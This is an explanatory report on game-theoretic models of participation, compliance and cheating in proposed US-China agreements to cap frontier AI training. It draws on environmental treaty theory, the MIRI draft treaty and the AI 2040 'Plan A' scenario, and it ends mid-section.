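# Modelling compliance and cheating in international AI agreements

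## What is a treaty model, and what would it mean to limit frontier AI training?

An international AI agreement is a set of commitments between states about how they develop or use artificial intelligence. The most far-reaching proposals would limit the training of frontier models, which are the most capable AI systems of their day. These proposals depend mainly on the United States and China, where companies build most of those systems. Economists and political scientists have long studied agreements on pollution, fisheries and nuclear weapons with treaty models, which are small mathematical games that predict which states will accept a limit and what they gain from it. Many of these models assume that every state that joins also keeps the rules. That assumption is harder to justify for a limit on AI training, because a state could break the limit secretly and might gain a lasting lead.

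### Four outcomes

A game in this sense has players, choices, payoffs and an equilibrium. The players are usually states, each treated as a single decision-maker. Each player picks from a short list of choices. A payoff is a number that sums up how good an outcome is for one state, including its effects on security, wealth and the risk of catastrophe. An equilibrium is a combination of choices, one per player, from which no player could gain by changing only its own choice. The model predicts that the players will reach an equilibrium, which can be bad for all of them.

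Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds such a game for a pause in frontier AI development. Two countries each choose between pausing (complying) and advancing (racing), which makes four possible outcomes. Four letters cover them: C is a state's payoff when both comply, T when it alone cheats and nobody answers, R when both race, and S when it alone complies. With the values that Gan uses as an illustration, and with state A's payoff written first, the table looks like this:

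| | B complies | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | C, C (2.5, 2.5) | S, T (0.6, 3.2) |
| **A races** | T, S (3.2, 0.6) | R, R (1.0, 1.0) |

If B complies, A gets 3.2 by racing (T) and 2.5 by complying (C). If B races, A gets 1.0 by racing (R) and 0.6 by complying (S). A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1.0 each, although they would have got 2.5 each if both had complied. A game with this ranking of payoffs, T > C > R > S, is a prisoner's dilemma.

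Gan derives the four values from chosen assumptions about survival, strategic control, catastrophe risk and cost, and concedes that no evidence guides the figures for what survival and control are worth to a government. The prediction that both sides race depends only on the ranking of the values, so it would be the same if T were 32 instead of 3.2. The sizes matter once a cheater might be discovered, because the state then has to weigh a possible 3.2 against a possible 1.0. Results for that case are therefore only as reliable as the assumed values.

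The prisoner's dilemma is a sensible starting point, but it assumes that governments rank T above C, which is the most disputable part of the ranking. Some people who want a treaty believe that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would kill everyone no matter who built it. A government that fully shared this belief would see no benefit in winning the race and would rank T below C. The game would then be a stag hunt, in which mutual compliance and mutual racing are both equilibria and only doubt about the other side pushes a state towards racing. This would be a much easier problem. But a cautious treaty would set its limit well short of the point where danger begins, and a government that feared superintelligence could still want a model somewhat stronger than its rival's. For violations of that size, T may well exceed C even for governments that hold this belief.

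### Joining, complying and punishing

A state makes at least three decisions about a treaty: whether to join and stay in (participation), whether to follow the rules while it is a member (compliance), and how to respond when another member breaks them (enforcement). Enforcement also covers the expectation that somebody will respond. Models often merge these decisions, and the table shows what this can hide.

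Suppose first that joining the treaty and complying with it are a single decision. Each state compares its payoff under a working treaty, 2.5, with its payoff in a race, 1.0, so both join and comply. Now suppose that members can decide whether to comply after they sign. Each can add 0.7 to its payoff by racing in secret, so both race and get 1.0. Both are still members, but the treaty has no effect.

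Adding the decision to punish can change the prediction again. If a cheater is certain to be discovered in time and its rival is certain to resume development in response, cheating yields 1.0 instead of 3.2. Complying yields 2.5, so mutual compliance becomes an equilibrium. This result depends heavily on that certainty and on the rival's willingness to respond. In this example, a state that discovers a violation would restart its own programme, because restarting yields 1.0 and waiting yields 0.6. If the payoff from waiting (S) were higher than the payoff from restarting (R), the state would wait, and its threat to restart would not be credible.

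Gan's game separates the three decisions and puts them in order. One country proposes a level of monitoring, meaning the collection of information about compliance, and the other accepts or refuses. Refusal leads to the race. If the other country accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each then chooses, without seeing the other's choice, to pause or to advance in secret. If one of them cheats and monitoring reveals it in time, the other decides whether to restart. An analyst solves such a game backwards, working out first how a state would respond to discovered cheating, then whether cheating would be worthwhile given that response, and finally what the treaty is worth to a state considering joining.

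In the model, mutual racing remains an equilibrium even after both countries accept the agreement, so good monitoring makes compliance possible but does not guarantee it. Signing is also weak evidence that a state intends to comply, because a state that intends to cheat loses only its share of the monitoring costs by signing. Apart from those costs, its payoff is 1.0 if it refuses to sign, 1.0 if it signs and is caught cheating, and 3.2 if it cheats undetected.

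The game also covers only a single round of decisions, and a cheater cannot change course halfway. Every finding of a violation is true, so the game excludes false alarms, which are findings against states that complied. Like most treaty models, it treats a country as one actor, although companies do most AI training. A government could fail to comply because it ordered a secret programme, or because a firm on its territory ran one without its knowledge.

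The history of nuclear weapons shows why staying out of a treaty, leaving it and cheating on it need separate terms. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without ever joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was a failure of participation but broke no promise under the treaty. A member can also leave openly, or suspend its part in an agreement, as Russia did in 2023 with New START, the last treaty that limited the American and Russian strategic arsenals. A state cheats when it breaks the rules in secret while remaining a member. Breakout is a violation that wins a decisive advantage before the others can respond. Much of the treaty literature calls an agreement "self-enforcing" when states want to join and stay without any outside authority to make them, which leaves open whether they would also want to comply.

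### What a training cap restricts

Developers train an AI model by having a computer adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, using a vast amount of data until the model performs well. Running the finished model for users is called inference. A training cap limits training but allows existing models to stay in use. It limits the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or elementary arithmetic steps, used to train one model.

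Advocates of a cap on training computation are worried about what AI models can do. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say they would prefer to limit capability directly. They settle for limiting computation because anyone who knows the hardware and the training plan can calculate the number of operations in advance, whereas nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before it is trained. Frontier training also leaves physical traces, because it takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that come from a few factories and use a lot of power.

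Training compute becomes a less reliable proxy for capability over time, however. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third every year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP four years from now would match one of about 8 × 10^25 FLOP today, so a state could comply with a fixed cap while its models kept improving. To prevent this, a treaty would have to either lower the cap regularly or ban research that makes training more efficient, and research is much harder to count than chips. States could also get around the cap by training existing models further, many of which anyone can download.

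### Two proposals

Two detailed proposals describe what states would have to comply with. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues in the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a full draft treaty with commentary. MIRI is a research organisation that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends a course it calls "Plan A".

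| | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Treaty text, article by article | Year-by-year story with technical supplements |
| Core | United States and China; other states join | United States and China; other states follow with little say |
| Limit | No training run above 10^24 FLOP; approval and monitoring above 10^22 | A shared ceiling on capability that rises in step, then a pause |
| Chips | Every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents declared and registered within 120 days | All chips located and moved to audited data centres |
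| Duration | Until development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, possibly decades | Deal in 2029, pause in 2035, restart in 2040 |

The MIRI draft measures computing capacity in units of Nvidia's H100 chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, more than almost any private person would spend. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations. The same cluster would need a hundred weeks, nearly two years, to reach the prohibited 10^24. An owner who stays below the registration threshold can therefore break the training rule only very slowly, unless he secretly links several such clusters.

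The prohibition would immediately rule out training runs of a size that developers already carry out. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. The draft lets people keep using these models but caps further training of any model that predates the treaty at 10^23 FLOP. For a run between the two main thresholds, the developer's government must report the plan in advance and open the code and data to inspection. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must then approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only methods from an approved list. A separate article restricts research towards more capable general AI to address the problem of improving algorithms.

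The draft treaty addresses the three decisions in different provisions. It encourages states to join by denying AI chips to those that stay out and allowing sanctions against them. It makes each government responsible for the companies on its territory, and a government that finds a forbidden training run must stop and report it. Violators could face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, then other measures to disrupt a dangerous project. An Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, holds authority under the treaty. Both must agree before the Council takes any new step, and either can veto decisions by the treaty's technical body. The Council must approve short-notice inspections of suspicious sites, so judging by that article's wording alone, either country could block an inspection of itself. To compensate, the draft leaves both free to verify compliance through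 their own intelligence services.

Scher and colleagues name secret projects by member states as one of the main ways the treaty could fail. They expect that leaders may one day weigh the risk of a rival's hidden programme against the risk of abandoning the treaty and racing to develop AI themselves. They also write that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

Plan A allows much more AI progress. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to the scenario, describes how the two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They then trace existing chips through sales records and the power draw of large sites, and finally gather them in data centres that each side's auditors may enter. From the early 2030s, companies train stronger models there under the common limit. When the models match the best human experts, development pauses and the models work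 on making more powerful AI safe. Development restarts soon after 2040 in the scenario, but the essay attributes that date to "narrative flow" and says the pause could last until 2100 if safety required it.

Plan A makes the unusual assumption that the United States makes only good choices, while every other country follows its incentives and cheats when it would benefit. It estimates that the American and Chinese governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and assumes that China hides the rest and trains on them. Both countries are audited, but the story doesn't include an American government that is tempted to cheat, and a Chinese planner would want to see that version too. China's reason for joining is plausible on its face, because it is behind and an enforced tie is better than a loss. The same reasoning makes the deal less attractive to the United States, which is ahead, and the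 story assumes its consent without explaining it.

A critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that Plan A is only half of a deal, because it explains at length how governments would monitor all use of computation but gives no procedures for making decisions. The plan gives little detail on what would happen if monitoring found a possible violation, or if the two governments disagreed about how fast the ceiling should rise. The MIRI draft has such procedures, but they include a mutual veto.

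Both proposals start with two countries, so the two-player table is a fair first sketch, though it leaves out third parties. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next-closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They estimate around six months if the United States paused alone, which is roughly the situation that S, the payoff of the lone complier, represents.

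### Where the talks stand

The United States and China are discussing AI but have not agreed on any limit to its development. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which differ slightly. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text has "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and "in November 2026".

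On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue when they met in Shenzhen the following week. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, and said the aim was to prevent misunderstanding between the two systems. The newspaper also noted that Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In the table's terms, Trump was giving more weight to T and S than to C.

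The presidents met on 19 November for about an hour. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The most concrete result came a day later, when Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement covers how armed forces use AI and does not limit what anyone may train. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but it is a weak source and the other accounts do not support it. It is unclear whether officials also held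 the promised November exchange as a separate session.

An incident channel can reduce the danger that one side mistakes an accident for an attack. It sets no rule for either government to follow, so there is nothing to verify or enforce. Competition over chips continues. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and Beijing objected. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

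## What do models predict when they assume that every member complies?

In the early 1990s, environmental economists began to use game theory to work out which countries would sign a treaty against pollution. Their standard model predicts that only a few countries will join a demanding treaty unless it offers some extra incentive. The model assumes that those who join will keep their promises, so its pessimistic prediction is about countries staying out of the treaty, not about members cheating.

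### The coalition model

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) starts from the fact that no third party can enforce a treaty between sovereign states. The version of the model that became standard has two stages. Each state first decides whether to join the treaty, and then all states decide how much to pollute. The members act as a single player and choose what is best for the group, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself.

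A coalition is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Economists took these tests from a 1983 study of price-fixing cartels, according to *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026). Cartels have a similar problem, because a firm outside the cartel benefits from the high price without cutting its own output.

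The models assume compliance in the second stage, where the group of members acts as a single player. Once a state has joined, the group decides for it, so the state cannot cheat.

### An example with ten states

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) uses a version of the game that needs only simple arithmetic. Suppose ten states each choose whether to restrain their pollution. Restraint lowers a state's own payoff by 1 and raises every state's payoff, including its own, by 0.3. A state that restrains alone therefore loses 0.7, so without a treaty nobody restrains and everyone gets 0. If all ten restrained, each would get 10 × 0.3 − 1 = 2, for a total of 20.

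Suppose some of the states form a coalition whose members restrain themselves while the outsiders don't. Each member of a coalition of three gets 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so the three would do better as a group without restraint. Each member of a coalition of four gets 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, so four is the size of the smallest coalition whose members gain from restraint.

The coalition of four is stable. If one member left, it would get 0 instead of 0.2, because the other three would stop restraining. An outsider gets 1.2 without restraining and would get only 0.5 as a fifth member, so no outsider joins. A coalition of five is not stable, because any member could raise its payoff from 0.5 to 1.2 by leaving while the other four kept restraining. Every larger coalition is unstable for the same reason.

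With four members, each member's restraint costs it 1 and provides benefits of 3 across the ten states, so total welfare is 12 − 4 = 8. This is 40% of what full cooperation would achieve, and each outsider gets six times as much of it as each member.

The four members stay because each one's departure would end the restraint of the other three. This threat works only in a coalition that has no members to spare, which is why small coalitions are the typical result. How small depends on the value of restraint. The following table keeps the cost at 1 and changes the benefit that each restraining state gives to everyone:

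| Benefit to each state | Members of the stable coalition | Total welfare with that coalition | Total welfare if all ten restrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 7 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 10 | 50 |

All ten states join when there is almost nothing to gain. When restraint is very valuable, it is worthwhile even if only two states take part, so the other eight can stay out without ending it. Barrett concludes that a treaty can sustain full cooperation among some 200 countries only when the total gains are small. The predicted coalitions are also small when states choose how much to pollute instead of whether to restrain. Grabisch and colleagues report that the early models typically predicted two or three members, and that a later version with quadratic costs and benefits allowed at most four, however many countries there were.

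### Ways to get a larger coalition

Economists have since found several conditions under which more countries join. A treaty can penalise countries that stay out. Barrett points to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which restricts trade between members and non-members and which nearly every country has joined. Barrett contrasts it with the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which had no such mechanism. A treaty can also require less of its members or penalise those that leave. Grabisch and colleagues find that an exit cost can enlarge the stable coalition.

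Some models predict that every country will join because they assume that a single departure would end the agreement. That assumption is hard to believe in the ten-state example. If one of the ten members left, the other nine would still get 1.7 each by continuing to restrain and 0 by stopping, so they would hurt themselves badly by carrying out the threat to end the agreement.

*Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016) shows that countries can have more reason to join an agreement when the model includes investment in green technology. A country that has already invested can cut its emissions cheaply, so the others will push it to accept a tighter limit in the next negotiation. Countries expect this and invest too little. A long agreement reduces the problem by postponing the next negotiation, but only a large coalition finds it worthwhile to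 commit for long. A country that stays out may therefore leave the others with a short agreement and weak investment, which makes staying out less attractive. Under some conditions, this produces the best possible outcome for all the countries.

These results concern joining, and many of them still depend on the original assumption that every member complies. In *On International Cooperation*, a survey of this research, Harstad (2024) explicitly assumes that countries can commit themselves to emission caps when he discusses participation and the length of agreements. He treats compliance as a separate problem in a later part.

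### What a cheating member would gain

*International Cooperation to Resolve International Pollution Problems* (Finus, 2004) lists three conditions for a stable treaty: every member is better off with the treaty than without it, no member gains by leaving, and no member gains by breaking the rules. It also sorts the literature into participation models and compliance models, because most models concentrate on only part of the problem.

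The coalition of four meets the first two conditions and fails the third. Suppose one member secretly stops restraining. The other three don't notice and keep restraining, so the cheater gets 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 instead of 0.2. If it had left openly, they would have stopped and it would have got 0. Cheating and leaving do the same thing to the environment, and their payoffs differ only because the other members notice leaving but not cheating. All four members have the same incentive to cheat. If they all do, total welfare falls from 8 to 0 while the treaty still has four members.

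Barrett assumed compliance in this part of his work to find out how much extra cooperation a norm of obeying treaties would produce. Legal scholars had argued that states generally obey the treaties they sign because they accept such a norm. Political scientists replied that states comply because most treaties require little that they would not have done anyway. Barrett granted the norm for the sake of argument and found that it produced no extra cooperation in the simplest case, where a state's restraint gives the same benefit to members and outsiders.

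He showed this by comparing the coalition model with a repeated game in which states can break the rules and the others can punish them. He set a demanding standard for credible punishment, under which the punishing states must prefer, as a group, to punish the violator rather than forgive it. In the example with four members, a violator gets 0.9 for one round. To make amends, it must then be the only state to restrain itself for a round, which gives it −0.7 and each of the others 0.3. The others would get only 0.2 each by resuming cooperation immediately, so they prefer to punish. Compared with the 0.2 it would get each round by cooperating, the violator gains 0.7 in the first round and loses 0.9 in the second, so a patient state would not break the rules.

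With five members the punishment fails, because each of the other four would get 0.3 by punishing and 0.5 by forgiving. The limit is therefore four members, the same as in the model that assumed compliance. Barrett explains that the worst a member can do by breaking the rules is to stop restraining itself altogether, which is also what it would do if it left. A treaty that can deter states from leaving can therefore deter them from cheating without any further enforcement.

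This argument is correct for violations that the other members see. In Barrett's repeated game, they see every violation after one round. If detection took two rounds, the violator would gain 1.4 before losing 0.9, so it would benefit from cheating. The treaty could require a longer period of amends, but that works only if the violator still needs the treaty by then. Harstad makes the general point that compliance can be harder to secure than participation. A state decides whether to join at the beginning, but it decides whether to comply every day, and a violator can expect the others to keep their promises until they observe the violation.

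Members of environmental treaties do break the rules. Finus cites more than 300 violations a year of the convention on trade in endangered species, and notes that customs officers regularly seized ozone-depleting chemicals that the Montreal Protocol had banned. But one smuggled shipment does little damage, so these treaties can still be useful despite a fair amount of cheating.

### A race that two countries could stop

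Most models of the AI race start with two countries choosing whether to slow down, rather than with a treaty. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American policy research organisation RAND, presents one such model. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risks. Exactly one country develops AGI first and receives a payoff of A, while the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

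The game is a prisoner's dilemma when a country's gain from improving its chance of coming first, (0.5 − x)(A − B), is greater than c. If c is greater, the game is a stag hunt.

Abraham and colleagues give no figures, but a few invented ones make the condition easier to follow. Let A be 10, B be 2 and x be 25%. Accelerating alone is then worth 0.25 × 8 = 2, before the cost of the added risk. With C, T, R and S as the payoffs from mutual restraint, racing alone, mutual racing and restraint alone, the results are:

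| Cost of the added risk (c) | C | T | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

In the first row, T is greater than C and both countries race. In the second row, neither country would want to race if it expected the other to hold back. In both rows R is greater than S, so a country that expects its rival to race will race too. One reason is that the model applies the full loss from catastrophe as soon as one country accelerates, so the second country adds no further risk by racing. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the result could change if two reckless programmes were more dangerous than one.

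The one-round game doesn't assume compliance, because each country freely chooses its pace, but it has no agreement to join and no way to respond to a violation. In the repeated version, each round ends without AGI with probability p, and countries can respond to a violation. If one country accelerates, both accelerate from the next round onwards. Mutual restraint can then be an equilibrium even where the one-round game is a prisoner's dilemma.

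With the figures in the first row, and leaving aside any profits from AI before AGI arrives, restraint holds if the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below 50%. A cheater's head start lasts only one round and helps only if AGI arrives during it. A "round" in this model is in effect the time a rival needs to notice a violation and react. If AGI had a 10% chance of arriving each month, a rival that took six months to react would still deter cheating, because the chance of AGI arriving within that time would be about 47%. At seven months, the chance would be about 52%, and cheating would be worthwhile.

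The repeated model derives compliance from the threat of a race, but it assumes that each country observes the other's choice after every round. Abraham and colleagues write that punishments work only if countries can detect violations, and they recommend better verification, but their mathematics does not include the possibility of missing a violation. Their punishment would also fail Barrett's test of credibility. After one round of cheating, both countries would get 6 by returning to restraint and 5 by racing, so both would have a reason to forgive.

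Another RAND analysis, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), suggests that repetition doesn't always help. It begins with a single-round game between the United States and China in which cooperation would bring the highest economic growth but each side sabotages the other. Root then adds repeated play, powerful new weapons and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and finds that each addition makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation could appear only when he adds accumulating risks that threaten both countries. Whether a longer game favours compliance therefore depends heavily on what states can do to each other during it.

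### Sharing knowledge with the country that is behind

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) derives an agreement that states would keep because it serves their own interests, even when they cannot fully observe each other. The country that is behind in a technology race, such as the one in AI, promises not to pursue a dangerous kind of technology, and the leader shares some of its other discoveries in return. The bargain has a precedent in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that promise not to seek nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power, partly through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

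Both countries accumulate knowledge at a rate that depends partly on luck. New technologies can cause accidents that harm both of them, and the first to reach a major milestone wins a large prize. The leader can't keep its rival out of the race by paying it money. If the leader pays everything at once, the rival can take the money and keep racing. If the leader pays in instalments, the rival knows from the start that the payments will stop once it is too far behind to catch up. Sharing knowledge keeps the rival close enough to resume the race if the sharing stops, so the leader has to continue.

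Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards for winning are high, two rival countries can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. If the gap is too large, the country that is behind cannot make the leader offer a deal.

The basic version assumes that both countries see everything the other does. Two extensions relax this assumption, first for what the leader sees of its rival and then for what the rival sees of the leader. An agreement remains possible under some conditions, partly because a leader can hardly profit commercially from a discovery while hiding it. Among these AI models, this is the clearest case of cooperation surviving imperfect monitoring.

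However, the result applies to a different bargain from a training cap. Only the country that is behind gives up a technology, while the leader continues its research and shares knowledge in return. The United States would have to help Chinese developers keep up, but its recent restrictions on chips and servers do the opposite. A later paper by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) studies how changes in the information available to competitors can promote cooperation in a race.

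### Reputation and rational restraint

Proposals for a training cap often rely on a less formal reason to comply. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks how a hypothetical cap agreed between China and the members of NATO should end. He deliberately assumes that no member can switch off another's AI infrastructure and that violations bring only minor material consequences, so members' main reason to comply is to protect their reputation.

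Finke recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. He compares different ways of ending or relaxing a cap, but he does not formally model whether members would keep to it in the meantime. He assumes that they would, and gives reputation as the reason.

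Reputation gives states only a weak reason to obey a rule they could break in secret, because a government's reputation suffers only if others discover the violation. Even then, the loss has to outweigh the gain from the violation. Finke writes that reputation is most valuable if countries with and without advanced AI continue to gain from trading with each other, which he considers uncertain. His survey of treaties also includes discouraging cases. Several parties to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, broke its spirit or its terms, and Boris Yeltsin admitted to a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention.

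Just before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in November 2026, *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) made the stronger claim that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. This is true if both governments rank mutual restraint above racing alone, as in the second row of the RAND example, but not in a single round of the first row's game, which is a prisoner's dilemma.

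If governments do have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, restraint can be rational only if a violation would probably lead to a timely response. The second part of Martin and Kelly's argument, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), is therefore very important to the first. They maintain that governments can constrain frontier AI development in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. An audit can show whether a state has kept a rule, but the state's reason to keep it depends on how other states would respond to the findings.

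### From emissions to AI

The best-known result of the environmental models is that few countries join a treaty. Barrett found in 1994 that treaties achieve little when many countries share a resource. This is much less worrying for AI, because only a few countries can train frontier models. With two states, the coalition model predicts that both will join. Suppose a state's restraint lowers its own payoff by 1 but gives each of the two states a benefit of 0.6. If both join, each gets 0.2. Neither leaves, because the other would then stop restraining and both would get 0. The same holds for every two-state prisoner's dilemma of this type, since by definition both states prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. Because the model assumes compliance, it predicts success in exactly the cases where cheating is the main danger. In this example, either state could get 0.6 instead of 0.2 by secretly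 breaking the rules.

Cheating on an AI agreement may also bring a different kind of gain from cheating on an environmental one. A country that secretly pollutes for a year saves some money, and the others can respond the following year, having lost little. A country that secretly trains a much stronger AI might win a lead that nobody can reverse. Stafford and Trager compare this with the difference between building more warships, where each ship adds less power than the one before, and building the first nuclear weapon, where the last step brings a large gain at once. They expect AI to bring some benefits along the way but to be more like the race for the first weapon. In the repeated game of Abraham and colleagues, the arrival of AGI ends the game, so a cheater who wins never faces the punishment that would come in the next round of a repeated environmental game.

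Outsiders also matter more. In the ten-state example, each state's restraint produces the same benefit whatever the others do, so four members are better than none. But if a single reckless developer could cause a global catastrophe, restraint by nine of ten capable states might achieve very little. Suppose restraint still costs 1 but brings each state a benefit of 3 only if all ten restrain. Then all ten might join, because each would get 2 and any departure would reduce this to 0. The stable coalition grows from four to ten, but it would fail if even one government did not believe in the danger or expected to gain more than 2 by going ahead.

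Such a government would also find racing more attractive as others slowed down, because it would have fewer competitors. Finke includes a right to withdraw from the cap mainly for this reason. He imagines an outsider that acquires enough chips to train at the limit and starts to build a data centre. Because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, he recommends that members give four months' notice before leaving. He puts the American lead over China at about seven months. A member that cheated instead of withdrawing openly would deprive its rivals of the four months to prepare.

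## When is it safe to assume compliance?

A modeller can defend leaving cheating out of a treaty model in two ways. First, a treaty that gives its members good reason to stay may also give them good reason to comply, in which case the modeller loses nothing by studying membership alone. Second, the members may value mutual restraint so highly that none wants to cheat. Both defences hold for some treaties, but for a limit on AI training they depend heavily on how much each government can see of what the other is doing.

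### Deterring exit

In *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), Barrett argues that if a treaty can't deter its members from leaving, it hardly matters whether they would have complied. Under international law, a state has to obey only the treaties it belongs to, and a member that gives enough notice can withdraw and end its obligations. For example, the legal publication Just Security explains that the United Nations climate convention lets any state that has belonged for more than three years leave one year after giving notice. The Trump administration announced in January 2026 that the United States would withdraw from the convention.

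The Kyoto Protocol required Canada to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) reports that Canada's emissions in 2005 were 30% above this target and that its government had given up on meeting it. Canada gave notice in 2011 that it would withdraw and left a year later, before it could be penalised for missing the target, so it had no need to hide its excess emissions.

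Barrett then argues that if a treaty can credibly punish leaving, noncompliance "will be deterred free-of-charge". Punishing a violator usually hurts the punishers too, for instance when they cut off trade with it, so a heavy punishment is harder to threaten credibly than a light one. The worst violation is to behave exactly like an outsider, so smaller violations need only lighter punishments, which are easier to threaten credibly.

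The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer fits this reasoning. Its members threatened outsiders with trade restrictions but did not specify a punishment for members who broke the rules. When Russia threatened not to comply, the others hinted that they would restrict its trade too, and by Barrett's account the hint was enough. A dispute at the World Trade Organization had a similar outcome. The United States kept steel tariffs that the organisation had ruled illegal, and the European Union drew up retaliatory tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as Florida citrus. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs in 2003, shortly before the European tariffs were due to begin.

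In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett counts the Montreal Protocol among the few environmental treaties that succeed. He argues that most do little to change states' behaviour because they fail to restructure incentives so that states benefit from cooperating. He sees free riding as the main obstacle.

Everybody could see the violations in the ozone and steel disputes, because Russia announced its own and a government can't collect a tariff in secret. The mathematical version of the argument also depends on violations being visible. In a footnote to his 1998 paper, Barrett explains that a member that fails to comply "will be indistinguishable from a country that free-rides". The two do the same damage, but the other members can respond only to what they know, and to them a secret cheater looks like a member in good standing.

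### Two states and a secret violation

In the earlier example with two states, restraint costs a state 1 and gives each of them 0.6. If state B complies for as long as it believes that A is complying, A has four options:

| What A does | What B does next | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | Keeps restraining | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Leaves after giving notice | Stops restraining | 0 | 0 |
| Breaks the rules openly | Stops restraining | 0 | 0 |
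| Breaks the rules in secret | Keeps restraining | 0.6 | −0.4 |

The argument about membership is correct except for the last row. Leaving and open violation provoke the same response, so a state that won't do one won't do the other. B's threat is also credible, because B would get −0.4 if it restrained itself alone and 0 if it stopped. Barrett treats two-state agreements as a special case for a related reason. Two patient states that interact repeatedly can sustain full cooperation even if they can renegotiate after a violation, but this may be impossible for three or more.

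A secret violation triples A's payoff and leaves B worse off than if there had never been a treaty. The defence therefore works only if other members can detect violations soon enough to respond. If they can't, compliance becomes a harder problem than participation, as Harstad warned it could, and participation becomes harder too. Suppose B intends to comply but thinks A may cheat. B gains 0.2 from the treaty if A complies and loses 0.4 if A cheats, so B expects to benefit from joining only if it puts the chance of cheating below one third. Modelling who joins before modelling who cheats leaves out this effect.

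Secrecy also changes which violations are hardest to deter. In the example, A gains 0.04 for every tenth of its restraint that it secretly drops, so a violation of one quarter raises its payoff from 0.2 to 0.3. Abandoning restraint altogether gains the most, so it would be the hardest violation to deter if B could see everything, but when B can't, small violations may be harder to deter because they are easier to hide. A would pick the largest violation it expected to get away with. Under a training cap, that might be a run slightly above the limit, or one that a government spread over several unregistered clusters.

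A modeller can still safely treat some breaches of a training cap as equivalent to leaving the treaty. If a government announced a forbidden training run, expelled the inspectors or built a huge undeclared data centre in view of satellites, its rival would know the deal was over. The two-state example suggests the prospect of a renewed race would deter such breaches whenever both states prefer the treaty to the race. This assumes that the violator doesn't gain a decisive lead before its rival resumes racing.

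### Preferring restraint to victory

The other defence of assuming compliance is that a state that prefers mutual restraint to winning has no reason to cheat, even if nobody would find out. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that states competing to build artificial superintelligence (ASI) have this preference. They call the situation a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt.

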